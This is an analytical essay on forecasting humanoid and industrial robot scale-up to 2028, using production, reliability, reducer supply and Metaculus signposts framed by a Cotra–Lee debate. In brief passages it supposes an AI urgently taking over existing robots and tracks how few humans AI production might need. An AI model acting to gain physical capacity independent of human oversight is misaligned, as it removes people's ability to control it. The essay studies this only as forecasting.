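Nobody will be able to observe a long working life directly by 2028, because even a robot that started today and never stopped would have run for only about 18,000 hours. A survival rate at 5,000 hours is available sooner. If the risk of failure were constant, the average life would be

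5,000 / −ln(*share still working*)

hours, which gives about 22,000 hours for 80% and 7,200 for 50%. At UBTech's average price of about $95,000, and 40% of a worker's speed, the robot alone would cost about $11 per hour of equivalent human work in the better case and $33 in the worse one. Joints wear with age, so the true averages would probably be lower.

#### Factories, parts and older robots

The thresholds for reducers follow from those for humanoids. The world now makes 5 million planetary and cycloidal reducers a year. If present buyers kept taking all of them, 960,000 humanoids with ten reducers each would need almost 10 million more, for a total of about 15 million. With 240,000 humanoids, the total would be 7.4 million. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028. A doubling would bring it to 10 million, between the two thresholds.

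If industrial robot installations follow the International Federation of Robotics forecast, they will reach about 750,000 in 2028. To pass a million by then, they would have to grow 24% a year worldwide, faster than China's 20% in 2025.

Lead time matters less for steady growth than it first appears. Suppose factories and their equipment can produce new capital worth a fraction *r* of their own value each year, and each new piece takes *T* years to come into use. The growth rate *g* then satisfies

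*g* = *r* × e^(−*gT*)

If *r* is 0.6, close to Binder's estimate for plants running as they do now, capital doubles in 14 months with no delay, 19 months with a nine-month delay and 24 months with an eighteen-month delay. Halving the delay from eighteen months to nine would therefore cut the doubling time by only a fifth. It would have a larger effect on when the first new factories opened.

The labour figure of about 167 hours per robot assumes that Agility's planned 500 staff each work 2,000 hours a year and that its plant makes 6,000 robots a year, which Denain and Rivière think it could. Tesla's Shanghai car plant needed about 54 hours per car in 2023. A humanoid factory that still used more than 50 hours per robot would be no more automated than a good car plant, and one that used fewer than 25 would need less than half the car plant's labour. Denain and Rivière's staffing range implies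 8 to 24 hours per robot, so if that range is right, an ordinary plant could pass the fast threshold of 25 hours just by being large.

#### Delays and false readings

| Signpost | When the figure appears | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids shipped | About two months after the period ends | Counts differ twofold and omit robots that makers keep |
| Unaided paid work | About two months later for buyers' industries, with no regular series for unaided hours | A trial in a car plant counts as manufacturing |
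| Success in unseen workplaces | Whenever a company or laboratory publishes | Companies choose the tasks and the runs |
| Survival to 5,000 hours | At least seven months after the robots start | Owners may retire working robots to buy better ones |
| Industrial installations | About nine months after the year ends | A swing in Chinese investment can move the world total |
| Reducer output | About two months later for one Chinese supplier, with no regular world total | A supplier can grow by taking customers from rivals |
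| Factory lead time | Once the plant reaches full output | Companies often count from groundbreaking to the first product |
| Labour per humanoid | Rarely | Buying finished joints moves the hours to a supplier |

These delays shorten the usable window. The count of industrial robots installed in 2028 will probably be published in September 2029, so the latest count available at the end of 2028 would be for 2027. For that year, the fast path gives about 810,000 installations and the official forecast about 700,000.

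Definitions also change from one release to the next. Manufacturing accounted for 17% of humanoid sales revenue in 2025, according to Counterpoint Research's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots*, and 13% of shipments in the first half of 2026 (Counterpoint Research, 2026). These figures can't be compared as a trend because factories tend to buy larger and more expensive models, which should make their share of revenue higher than their share of shipments. The later release describes the manufacturing share as rising.

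Similarly, anyone tracking only industrial robot installations in China would have underestimated how fast Chinese factories were expanding robot production in 2025. Output rose 28% that year, while installations rose 20%. Part of the difference came from exports, which grew by almost half, according to figures on the Shanghai Stock Exchange's site.

### Reading the signposts together

#### Output rises but useful work does not

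Robots for parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of the growth in humanoid shipments in the third quarter of 2026, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). Some of those robots may do real work as guides or shop assistants, but the growth is little evidence of the shift towards factories that Counterpoint forecast for 2027.

If humanoid shipments kept doubling every nine months through 2028, makers would have built about 600,000 humanoids by the end of that year. This would show that companies can expand production of complicated machines quickly, which Lee's experience with delivery robots had given reason to doubt. It would not show whether the machines could replace workers. In the debate with Lee, Cotra adds that if AI became good enough to run the existing robots, it would have a large number of them to run. They would be a useful start for an AI that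 needed robots urgently, provided they had not worn out.

Rising investment in humanoid robots would not show that the robots had become useful. State of AI's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* describes a forecast that funding would trail off as companies struggled to find paying uses. Instead, funding roughly doubled to $3 billion in 2025, because investors were betting on what better AI might make possible. The forecasters now watch whether customers renew their contracts, how many hours the robots work, how often people intervene and what maintenance costs. Renewals at full price would be especially good evidence, because a customer who has used a robot for a year knows what it is worth.

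#### Skill improves but parts run short

Suppose robots pass a 99% success rate on new jobs in 2027, orders jump, and production stalls near half a million humanoids a year because reducers have run out. Both views expect shortages when demand jumps, but they differ over how long the shortages last. The stall alone would therefore not support the slow view, but its length would be the best test so far of which view is right.

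The evidence would be how quickly suppliers increased reducer output. On Denain and Rivière's minimum path, output grows to about 1.3 times its level each year. A response like those to past demand shocks would raise that to between 1.8 and 2.9 times, and growth within that range would support their middle position. If output instead grew fivefold in a year, with AI designing the tooling and training the workers, that would be the first strong evidence for the fast view from a real bottleneck. If growth stayed below 1.8 times despite high prices and plenty of money, better thinking would seem to help much less than the fast view assumes.

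Robot makers could also respond to the shortage by designing robots with wheels or simpler hands. Humanoid output might then understate the growth in physical capacity, so an observer would also need to count two-armed wheeled robots.

#### China speeds up and the West does not

This pattern is likely. Chinese factories installed a fifth more industrial robots in 2025 than in 2024, while installations fell in Japan and Germany. Chinese companies also make nearly all humanoid robots.

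A wide gap between Chinese and Western growth would be evidence that physical laws don't limit growth to the Western pace, since the same machines and materials are available in both places. It would suggest that the difference comes from permits, local suppliers and experienced builders. AI might supply some of the experience, but it can't move a cluster of gearbox factories to the US. The gap would also mean that, in the race *AI 2027* describes, a US company with the best AI might still depend on Chinese factories for its robots.

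Chinese growth would be more informative if it came from private firms buying robots without subsidies rather than from state orders, while Western firms waited two years for a building and an electrical transformer.

#### AI leaps ahead and nothing physical changes

The strongest evidence against the fast view would be much better AI alongside flat physical trends. If AI took over most research and engineering in 2027, but factory lead times, supplier growth and robot reliability had hardly changed by the end of 2028, supporters of the fast view could no longer give their usual explanation that AI had not yet reached that point. Some delay would still be expected. On any recorded timetable, a factory that AI began planning in mid-2028 would not reach full output before 2029, so the earliest changes would appear in design times, equipment orders and the speed of production ramps already under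 way.

### Two signposts with a common cause

Treating related signposts as separate evidence can make an observer far too confident. An example can use the same invented starting probability of 25% for the fast view and two of the thresholds above: humanoid output over 960,000 in 2028, and reducer output over 15 million.

Suppose the observer thinks the output threshold has a 40% chance of being met if the fast view is right and a 10% chance if the slow view is right, a likelihood ratio of 4. For the reducer threshold, the chances are 45% and 15%, a ratio of 3. These figures already allow for the possibility that capable AI has not arrived. If both thresholds were met, multiplying the ratios would give 12, which would turn odds of 1 to 3 for the fast view into 4 to 1, or an 80% probability.

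Making a million humanoids requires a great many reducers, so if humanoid output passes its threshold, reducer output almost certainly will too, with a probability of, say, 95% on the fast view and 90% on the slow one. The chance of both passing is then 0.40 × 0.95 = 38% on the fast view and 0.10 × 0.90 = 9% on the slow one. The correct likelihood ratio is 38/9, or 4.2.

| What happens in 2028 | Chance on the fast view | Chance on the slow view | Confidence in the fast view afterwards |
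|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 38% | 9% | 58% |
| Only humanoids pass | 2% | 1% | 40% |
| Only reducers pass | 7% | 6% | 28% |
| Neither passes | 53% | 84% | 17% |

Humanoid output alone would have raised confidence to 57%, so the reducer figure adds one percentage point instead of the 23 that multiplying the ratios would add. If neither figure passed, multiplying the ratios would lower confidence too far, to 13% instead of 17%.

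A signpost with a different cause would add more evidence. One example is the share of robots still working after 5,000 hours, which depends mainly on engineering and wear. A company can sell many robots that don't last, but survival and sales are still partly linked because buyers order more of a robot that lasts.

### Forecasts on record

When Epoch AI published Denain and Rivière's work, it also opened a series of questions on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. Metaculus lists ten questions in the series. These estimates for the robotics questions date from early December 2026, except the one for personal computers, which dates from June and comes from Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*.

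| Question | Estimate | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| When can commercially available robots build a personal computer on their own? | August 2030 | 19 |
| When can general-purpose robots build a small house on their own? | August 2032 | 16 |
| What share of high-precision reducers will Chinese makers ship by the end of 2030? | 67.3% | 11 |
| Will anyone launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031? | 80% | 31 |
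| How many robotics companies will pass a valuation of $100 billion before 2032? | 4.49 | 15 |
| What is the most drone deliveries anyone will count in a year before 2031? | 500 million | 12 |
| Will Russian or Ukrainian forces deploy a million ground robots in a year before 2031? | 25.1% | 53 |
| Will a military deploy 5,000 quadrupeds in an active conflict zone before 2031? | 50% | 85 |

The two questions about building things bear most directly on the dispute. A robot that could build a house alone would have to cope with a changing site, many tools and mistakes by earlier robots. It would remove much of the reason to think construction must wait for people. The estimate of 2032 is much closer to Cotra's ten years for self-sufficient AI than to Lee's fifty, although a house is far simpler than a chip plant. But only 16 people made forecasts, so a few confident ones could move the estimate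 by years.

An 80% chance of a $500 billion project is striking because that much money could create the demand shock Denain and Rivière assume. At $30,000 each, that sum would pay for about 17 million humanoids. But the announcement would be weak evidence, since companies and governments often announce more than they spend.

The question about ground robots is a test of how fast growth can be in wartime, when buyers care more about speed than price. Forecasters on Metaculus put Ukraine's deployments at 15,000 in 2025 and expected 30,000 in 2026. Going from 30,000 to a million by 2030 would take about five doublings in four years, or one every nine and a half months. Forecasters think that is unlikely, even with an army as the customer. These machines have wheels or tracks and need few of a humanoid's precision joints, so a shortage of parts for legs and hands would not explain slower growth.

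In July 2026, 112 forecasters on a separate Metaculus question, *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*, gave a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video would sell for under $20,000 before 2030. A "yes" would be weak evidence about factory work unless the robot also learned those tasks reliably.

Most of these questions stay open past 2028, so at first observers will learn more from changes in the estimates than from the outcomes. Robotics will have progressed more slowly than forecasters expected if the estimated date for the house is still about six years away at the end of 2028, and faster if that date has moved up to 2030.

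### What would change Cotra's and Lee's minds

Cotra and Lee ended their debate by naming what they would watch over the next two to three years. Cotra would plot the improvement of robot hands and the rate at which companies make humanoids. Cotra also expects general-purpose robot control to improve meaningfully within a couple of years, and would push back the forecast for the robot route if control were "totally stagnant". Progress in 2026 already rules out stagnation, since robots have folded shirts with unfamiliar arms about as well as human operators did and have learned simple tasks from a single demonstration.

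Lee would take a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, as a sign of having been wrong, but was discussing cheap, reliable robots whose only weakness was poor hands. Shipments almost quadrupled in the year to mid-2026. This meets only part of Lee's test, because today's robots are getting cheaper but their reliability is mostly unknown. Lee accepts that costs fall predictably once mass production begins, but says progress in repairability is much harder to predict. A published repair record for several thousand humanoids would therefore probably do more to change Lee's mind than another doubling of shipments.

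Cotra would count the spread of specialised machines as progress, but Lee would learn less from it. If humanoids made up a growing share of the workforce, Lee could imagine that share reaching 100% "after a decade or so".

Cotra's proposed count of the people that AI production still needs would help settle this. Cotra guesses that the number is in the tens of millions. If it were 30 million today and fell to 3,000 in ten years, it would halve every nine months on average and reach about 5 million by the end of 2028. If the same fall took Lee's fifty years, it would halve every 45 months and still be about 21 million at the end of 2028. The two paths would be easy to tell apart if the decline were steady. But Cotra expects the biggest changes after AI has transformed AI research, so a number that had hardly moved by 2028 would count against a steady decline more than against Cotra's forecast.
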